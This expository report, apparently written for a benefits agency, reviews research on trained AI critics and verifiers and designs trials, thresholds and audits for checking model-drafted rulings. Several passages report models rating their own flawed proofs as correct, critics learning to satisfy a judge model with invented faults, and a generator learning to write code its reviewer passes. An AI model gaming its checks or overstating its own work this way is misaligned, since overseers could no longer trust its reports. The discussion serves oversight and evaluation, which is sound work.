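A single model that both writes and checks answers is simpler to maintain than two, and it can correct its work before anyone else sees it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built one for mathematical proofs. Proofs have no final number to check against an answer key, so experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to list each proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted score and the expert's.

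Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They had experts grade the verifier's analyses, trained a second model to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's original reward by the predicted grade. The second model's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, because that model's grades were also part of the reward, an independent reading by experts might have found a smaller gain.

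Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the reward model for a proof generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on an accurate, well-founded self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the generator reports the flaws and 0 if it rates the proof as correct.

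The final model both generated and checked the proofs. In its most intensive setting, it kept a pool of 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each new one, and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. This is good evidence that training can make self-assessment much more honest. It doesn't show that one model is better than two, because there was no version with a permanently separate verifier to compare it with. Training also rewarded the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so it would have rewarded the generator for approving any flaw the verifier missed.

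*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result. It trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the examples asking for a program and 20% asking for a verdict on an existing program. The mixture made the 4-billion-parameter model better at writing code, with an average of 47.2 over several benchmarks, compared with 45.7 when all the examples asked for programs and 44.5 when all asked for verdicts.

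But the training did not make the model a reliable judge of its finished work. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program, then chose the program with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve the results. They suggest the model could not check its answers because it no longer had the reasoning behind them.

That explanation fits the contrast with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, since a proof contains its own reasoning and a program mostly does not. But the two models also differed in training. The coding model practised on programs by a different model, whereas the proof verifier practised on proofs by the generator it would have to check. The coding model's reward did not test whether its criticisms were real, and a program counted as right if it passed at least 80% of its tests. A benefits ruling states its reasons, as a proof does, so the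 agency could try one model for both jobs. The agency would have to include the model's own rulings in training and have people check the faults the model reports.

### Checking a draft against its sources

A critic can also learn to look things up. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Med-TIV, a verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, to search about 24 million passages from medical abstracts and textbooks while judging an answer. They trained it in two rounds, each using 20,000 labelled answers, half right and half wrong. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict in the required format. In one example, a draft answer attributed a cancer patient's hearing loss to the wrong class of drug. The verifier looked up the usual treatment, found that cisplatin was the more likely cause, and rejected the draft.

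For the main test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 answers to each question in MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing examination. Med-TIV removed the answers it judged wrong, and a majority vote among the rest decided the final answer.

| Method | Right answers on MedQA |
|---|---|
| One answer | 61.0% |
| Majority vote | 66.4% |
| Med-PRM, an earlier verifier with a fixed set of retrieved documents | 70.0% |
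| Med-TIV | 75.3% |

The advantage shrank with a better generator, Qwen2.5-32B. A majority vote was right 75.3% of the time, and Med-TIV raised that to only 76.0%. The model underlying the verifier can answer 70.9% of MedQA questions by itself, so some of the gain with the smaller generator probably came from having a more knowledgeable checker. Zhang and colleagues compared Med-TIV with other medical verifiers, but not with self-critique or an untrained version of the same verifier. In a separate test, adding search to the training raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.5%. Search might help more with facts that a model cannot have learned, such as those in a claimant's file.

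Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a critic for the much narrower job of finding where a model has cited the wrong value from a table or left out a relevant row. Nine models with 1.7 to 20 billion active or total parameters made such errors in 6% to 46% of their responses to one set of table questions. Telling a model not to misquote or omit anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

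Almost half of that model's responses with a reading error still ended in the right answer, so a reward based only on final answers would have scored them as correct. At the agency, a similar error could leave a false income figure in a ruling that happens to reach the right result, and that figure might then affect a later claim.

The 4-billion-parameter critic was trained first by imitation and then with a reward for correct verdicts, using responses from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Its average F1 score was 78.2%, up 8.65 points from before training, and it also helped larger models. To estimate how much such checks could achieve, Yang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the right answers and had it select the responses with the fewest reading errors. On questions where only some responses had these errors, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 70.4%. A majority vote did about as well,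 at 70.8%, but combining the two reached 73.5%, so the check added to what voting achieved alone.

### Rewards for decisions with no answer key

The agency can use the verdict reward wherever it has a trustworthy label. For claims about what a file contains, it can get labels by comparing the ruling with the file, for example to check that the ruling copied the income correctly and mentioned every medical report. Planted errors also provide labels, because the agency knows which drafts it altered and where. Judgments about disability need expert scores like those for the proofs, and these will be noisier because the agency's assessors disagree more than mathematicians do about a proof.

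The archive does not solve this problem, because recorded decisions and tribunal reversals are as biased when used as rewards as when used as labels. Real outcomes are also scarce, so Wang and colleagues' critic for coding agents relied on a rubric.

Shao and colleagues' automatic labelling method could extend a small set of expert scores. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and meta-verification checks whether the faults it reports are real. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses are confirmed, the proof gets that low score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof is labelled right. In their last two rounds, this method replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every analysis missed an error in one of the agency's rulings, the process would label that ruling as right and train the critic to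 approve others like it. Experts should therefore keep scoring a random sample that includes rulings with no reported faults.

Even with sound labels, the agency has to choose its rewards carefully. If 90% of the training drafts are right, a critic that approves everything earns an average verdict reward of 0.9. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong drafts prevents this, but the critic will then tend to object to any draft that is more suspicious than average, which at the agency means any draft with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it judges 80% of right drafts and 80% of wrong drafts correctly, then in 10,000 drafts it will catch 800 wrong rulings and raise 1,800 false alarms. The agency can reduce the false alarms by giving a larger reward for approving a right draft, and should set that reward based on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review.

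A reward based on revisions needs a baseline, because a generator may do better on a second attempt regardless of the critique. The agency could subtract the success rate of revisions made after a plain request to try again. It should also withhold the reward from critiques that dictate a new ruling without identifying a fault.

Judge models make these rewards easier to produce, but the critic then learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. Xi and colleagues trained a critic of news summaries with scores from a reward model. The revised summaries scored higher, and the critic became much better at predicting the scores. The test used the same reward model, however, so it could not show whether the summaries were more accurate. If the agency uses a judge in training, its assessors should check a sample of the critiques against the files and count how many of the reported faults are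 real. This is quicker than searching for faults from scratch, and it catches a critic that has learned to reach the right verdict for invented reasons.

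## Comparing the critic with self-critique and putting it to use

Keeping a trained critic will cost the benefits agency money every year, so the agency should first find out whether the critic catches more of the generator's errors than self-critique does. It can't learn this from published results, because most of them compare a trained checker with an untrained one, on mathematics or code. The agency will have to run a trial on its own drafts.

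### Four critics, one set of drafts

Replacing self-critique with a trained critic from another family changes both the training and the model. The trial needs four critics to separate the effects of these two changes. This table shows invented catch rates, on the assumption that all four critics raise the same number of false alarms.

| | Generator's own model | Model from another family |
|---|---|---|
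| No further training | Self-critique in a fresh context: 50% | Outside model: 58% |
| Trained on the agency's cases | Trained sibling: 65% | Trained outsider: 70% |

Each column keeps the starting model the same, so the difference within it is the effect of training, which is 15 percentage points for the generator's model and 12 for the other. This comparison works best if the sibling starts from the same weights as the generator, as CriticGPT and ChatGPT did. Each row keeps the amount of training the same, and changing the model family adds 8 points without training and 5 with it. An agency that tested only self-critique and the trained outsider would see a 20-point gain and might credit it to independence, even though most of it came from training.

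The outside model's 8-point lead could also mean that it is better at checking rulings in general. The agency can test this by swapping the roles, so that the outside model drafts rulings on the same files and both untrained models check them. If the outside model again leads by 8 points, now on its own errors, it is just the stronger checker. If the generator's model leads by 8 points instead, each model is better at catching the other's mistakes, as we would expect if independence helps.

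All four critics should check the same drafts, written by the generator in normal use, with the errors it made naturally. The cases should be later than any in the training data, so a critic can't do well by remembering a file or an old rule. Each critic should get the same documents and search tools, and an equally careful prompt.

The trained critic and self-critique should also get equal computation, because training can make critiques much longer, as it did with RefCritic. If the agency's trained critic uses 3,500 tokens per draft, self-critique should get 3,500 too, perhaps for repeated checks or a procedure like MirageCheck. The agency should also have each critic give every draft a score, and use a separate set of cases to choose cutoffs at which both critics object to the same share of correct drafts, say 10%. Otherwise a critic could catch more wrong drafts just by objecting to more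 drafts overall.

Finally, the agency should decide how it will analyze the data before it sees any results. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), which repeats an earlier experiment, is a good example. It froze the design and analysis scripts before the main run, and recorded the date and reason for each later change. It also audited the benchmark's labels and found buggy programs whose tests never tried the input that triggers the bug.

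### Who decides which drafts are wrong

Experts should decide each case from the file before they see the draft or any critique, and write down their ruling and main reasons. A second expert can do the same for a sample of the cases, and a third can settle disagreements.

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can mark drafts in medicine, which would save experts time. Physicians and senior medical interns first scored models' written diagnoses of rare cases on seven qualities, including diagnostic accuracy and clarity of writing. This produced 142 confirmed failures, which had scored 0.25 or less out of 1. Four automated judges then scored the failures, given the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. The table shows how often each judge gave a failure a passing score of at least 0.75.

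| Judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 100% |

The result is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. They were small or old models, and the test contained only failures, so we can't tell from it how they treat good answers. A "failure" could also be an answer with the right diagnosis but poor reasoning. When GPT-4o mini scored the diagnosis itself, it approved only 15.5% of the wrong ones, but it approved 97% of the answers that failed because they didn't properly consider other diagnoses. A judge that has the right answer can apparently compare conclusions much better than it can assess reasoning. The agency could use one to compare the award in a draft with the expert's award, but people should still assess the reasons.

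People find this hard too. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to assess its code reviewer, and they still struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code, and finding out only after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right.

Some of the critics' flags will therefore point to real faults that the experts missed. If the agency gets a second opinion only on flags counted as false alarms, it can reclassify some as correct but can't discover that a flag counted as correct was wrong, which favours the critic that flags most. A fairer method is to have a new panel reread a random mix of flagged and unflagged drafts without knowing which were flagged.

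### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose self-critique catches 60% of wrong drafts and the trained critic catches 70%. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the *power* of the trial), and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If each critic checks different cases, the number of wrong drafts needed for each is

(1.96·√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84·√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²,

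where *a* and *b* are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With 0.6 and 0.7 the answer is 356. Because only one draft in ten is wrong, experts would have to check about 3,560 decisions for each critic, or 14,240 for all four.

It takes far fewer if every critic checks the same drafts. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, give the calculation for two medical tests on the same patients, and it works equally well for two critics. It depends on *ψ*, the share of wrong drafts that one critic catches and the other misses. With *d* for the difference in catch rates, the number of wrong drafts is

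(1.96·*ψ* + 0.84·√(*ψ*² − *d*²(3 + *ψ*)/4))² ÷ (*ψ*·*d*²).

| How the critics' catches overlap | *ψ* | Wrong drafts needed | Decisions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained critic catches everything self-critique does, and more | 10% | 56 | 560 |
| Partial overlap | 30% | 229 | 2,290 |
| The overlap is no more than chance would give | 46% | 357 | 3,570 |

Even in the last row, the trial needs only 3,570 decisions if both critics check the same ones, compared with 7,120 if they check different ones. A critic adds most to self-critique when it catches different errors, but then the trial also needs the most cases to show a difference in catch rates. The agency should therefore also report, from the same data, the share of self-critique's misses that the new critic catches.

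Nobody knows *ψ* in advance, so Stark and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest possible sample, here 560 decisions, then estimating the error rate and *ψ* from it and recalculating the total sample size. The person doing this must not look at which critic is ahead. In their simulations, looking at only those two quantities did not raise the risk of a false finding.

The 100 natural errors that the agency set aside when it labelled drafts are too few for this trial. With a *ψ* of 30%, they could reliably reveal only a difference of about 15 points or more. If each file takes an hour, one expert would need more than a year to check 2,290 decisions.

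The analysis uses McNemar's test, which counts only the drafts on which the critics differ. For example, out of 229 wrong drafts, the trained critic might catch 46 that self-critique misses, and self-critique might catch 23 that the trained critic misses. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the standard and "mid-p" versions of the test detect real differences considerably more often than the "exact conditional" version. The agency should also name one main comparison in advance, because four critics make six pairs, and the critics in one of those pairs may differ by chance.

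If the agency will adopt the critic only when it proves better on both catches and false alarms, and each test has 80% power, the chance of passing both is only about 64%. It is usually enough to require more catches and no meaningful rise in false alarms. The sample would include about 2,060 correct drafts, enough to measure a 10% false-alarm rate to within about 1.3 points.

### From catch rates to workload

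The agency cannot work out how many staff it will need from the catch rate alone. Suppose the winning critic flags 80% of wrong rulings and 10% of right ones, and that 1,000 of the year's 10,000 drafts are wrong. It will flag 800 wrong rulings and 900 right ones, a total of 1,700, or about seven each working day. Of these flags, 47% will be correct. The other 8,300 drafts will pass, including 200 wrong ones.

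Resolving disagreements also takes work that a count of readings leaves out. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. The number of independent readings by people halved and cancer detection did not fall, but 38% more cases needed further discussion to settle. The agency should budget for the officials who resolve flags as well as those who read them.

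### OpenAI's code reviewer

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer, a successor to CriticGPT, was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every internal change. The reviewer is specially trained and shares the code generator's underlying model, so it is similar to the trained sibling in the agency's trial.

Trębacz and colleagues put *precision* (the share of the reviewer's comments that are right) ahead of *recall* (the share of real faults that it reports) because people switch off or ignore a tool that wastes their time. They also keep this reviewer separate from the one that scores code during the generator's training, which can be over-sensitive because no person has to read its complaints. If the agency uses a critic to provide rewards in training, it should not assume that the same critic is suitable for officials to use.

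Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of usefulness, since an author may follow a bad comment or ignore a good one. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of AI comments in 341 open-source projects, found a similar rate for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. People had marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. The researchers then read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. In 114 of them the developer had in fact accepted the advice, and in 67 the advice was wrong. In another 112 the code was that way on purpose, but the tool had no information showing this. A benefits critic will raise similar objections if the file doesn't include the reason for a ruling.

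OpenAI's figures on how well a model checks its own kind of work are mixed. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on changes that Codex had written entirely, compared with 53% for changes by people. When the researchers cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its recall also fell faster on model-written code. That test counted only faults that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many the reviewer and the people both missed. The agency's drafts all come from a model, which is a good reason not to reduce the critic's computation before measuring how many more errors it would miss.

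### Setting the threshold

Trębacz and colleagues also give a rule for when a comment is worth making. Let *P* be the chance that the comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost for a person to verify it, and *F* the extra harm of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

*P*·*S* − *V* − (1 − *P*)·*F*.

This is positive when

*P* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*).

Suppose an official takes half an hour to check a flag, and a false alarm adds another quarter of an hour in delay and lost trust. A misspelt name might take an hour to put right later, so the critic should flag one only if the probability of an error is above 60%. If the agency values preventing a wrongful refusal at 100 hours, the threshold for flagging a possible wrongful refusal drops to 0.75%.

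The next table applies these costs to one critic at three settings, again with invented catch and false-alarm rates. The last two columns give the net benefit in hours per 10,000 drafts, first if all 1,000 errors are minor slips and then if all are wrongful refusals.

| Setting | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Net benefit, minor slips | Net benefit, wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
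| Flag only near-certain faults | 400 | 90 | 82% | 133 | 39,700 |
| Flag probable faults | 800 | 900 | 47% | −275 | 78,900 |
| Flag anything suspicious | 950 | 3,150 | 23% | −1,888 | 92,200 |

OpenAI's preference for precision is right for minor slips, where only the strictest setting is worth using. For wrongful refusals, recall matters more than precision, and the agency should accept three false alarms to catch one error. It makes sense for the same critic to use a high threshold for wording and a low one for anything that could change an award.

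The value of 100 hours is a judgment about harm to claimants, and someone accountable should make it openly. The calculation also assumes that officials keep reading carefully when three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Officials might start to ignore the flags, as programmers can with a noisy tool, but the agency can require them to record a response to each one. It should also track how long they spend on each flag, because a required response can become automatic.

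When the stakes are this high, officials should not skip a draft just because the critic found no problems. Reading all 8,300 accepted drafts at an hour each would take 8,300 hours, and catching all 200 errors would be worth 20,000 hours, so the reading would be worthwhile if officials caught more than about 42% of the errors. An agency without enough staff for this should at least have officials read the accepted drafts with the highest risk scores. If refusals do more harm than grants, officials should read all the refusals before any grants.

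### What people do with the critic's output

Even a good critic may not improve the final decisions. People who rely too much on an automated aid make *errors of commission*, when they follow bad advice, and *errors of omission*, when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag.

The experimental evidence for errors of commission is strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was fictional and was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the size of the effect in a real clinic could be quite different.

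Errors of omission matter more to the agency, because an approved draft attracts no attention. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists found 81% of cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found only 16 that they had missed. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so the AI made them more cautious about recalling patients, which led them to miss some cancers. A smaller experiment with 29 programmers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), found that those who started from an automated review looked mainly at the parts of the code it flagged. They didn't find a greater number of serious faults than programmers working alone, and they saved no time.

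Programmers have noticed the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Most thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. The developers suggested useful remedies for most of their difficulties with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

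*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that this doesn't help when the AI raises no alert, because there is no recommendation to hold back. They call the resulting false reassurance "AI omission trust", but propose it only as an untested hypothesis. Their argument is right about systems that ask for a first opinion only on flagged cases. An official who records her decision on every case before learning whether the critic flagged it would avoid both over-relying on its flags and being falsely reassured when there are none. But she would have to read every file, so the critic would save her no work.

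A practical compromise is to ask for a first opinion on flagged drafts, and never to label unflagged drafts "checked" or "approved". Each flag should link to the page of the file that supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort. An official who can open the disputed medical report in one click is more likely to notice if the critic has misread it.

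The trial therefore needs a second stage that includes officials. The agency would randomly assign new drafts to officials working alone, with self-critique or with the trained critic, then compare the final rulings with blind expert answers. It could sensibly score this test as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does, by judging the final product and separately counting the errors that review fixed and those it introduced. The ranking of critics may also change when people filter their output, as contractors filtered out some of CriticGPT's invented faults.

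This stage should keep the natural error rate of about 10%. In the mammography study, half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists reading them without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women, whereas radiologists who had read the same images in ordinary screening found 61% and cleared 98%. The two groups were different radiologists, but part of the difference probably came from the study group knowing or sensing that cancer was common. Officials who expect half of the drafts to be wrong will likewise read more suspiciously than they would in their normal work.

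### Auditing what the critic accepts

Once the critic is in use, the easiest figures to collect will be the least informative. Officials investigate only the flagged drafts, so the agency learns how many flags are right but not how many accepted drafts are wrong. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with refusals nobody appeals.

Rajput and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini checked the answers, and a stronger model replaced the rejected ones with corrections. The researchers also retrained the small model on the corrections. GPT-4o mini judged about 3% of the answers that reached the user to be wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, because retraining made the small model worse and GPT-4o mini did not detect the decline. This was a single training run, but the gap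 is probably too wide to be due to luck.

The remedy is a monthly audit in which experts decide a random sample of accepted cases afresh from the case file, without seeing the ruling or knowing that the critic passed it. Suppose the agency audits 500 of its 8,300 accepted drafts in a year and finds 12 errors, or 2.4%. The true rate is then probably between 1.4% and 4.1%, or about 115 to 345 wrong rulings. This estimate is imprecise, but it would reveal a serious failure. Even an audit that finds no errors in 300 drafts is compatible with an error rate of 1%.

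Audits are better for measuring missed errors than for reducing them. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, feeding the results of random audits back into training lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, even though the audits covered 40% of items. Most of the auditing effort went to cases the verifier already handled well. Using four verifiers with separate blind spots lowered the error rate to 14%, but real models' blind spots overlap. The agency should keep using its random sample to measure missed errors, and look for training examples in the kinds of cases where the audit finds errors.

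### When the generator changes

The trial's result applies to one generator, and stronger generators tend to make errors that are harder to catch. A new drafting model, prompt or benefit rule is therefore a reason to test the critic again. If the critic was trained from the same model as the generator, replacing the generator also means deciding whether to train a new critic from the new model. OpenAI also worries that, because its generator and reviewer are the same model, training could teach the generator to write code that its reviewer passes.

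If a better generator gets only 2% of drafts wrong, a critic with the same catch and false-alarm rates raises 1,140 flags per 10,000 drafts, and only 14% of them are right. The agency may then need a higher threshold for minor faults. A new trial that needs 229 wrong drafts would take about 11,450 expert decisions instead of 2,290.

The experts' own rulings are more useful here than marks on old drafts. The new generator can draft the same held-out files, and the agency can compare those drafts with the stored rulings with little effort. Experts then need to read only the drafts that differ, plus a random sample of the rest to check the reasoning. The files must stay out of all training data, and the agency has to retire a stored ruling once the rule behind it changes. Until the new results are in, officials should read more of the accepted drafts, because they can no longer use the old catch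 rate to estimate how many errors are getting through.
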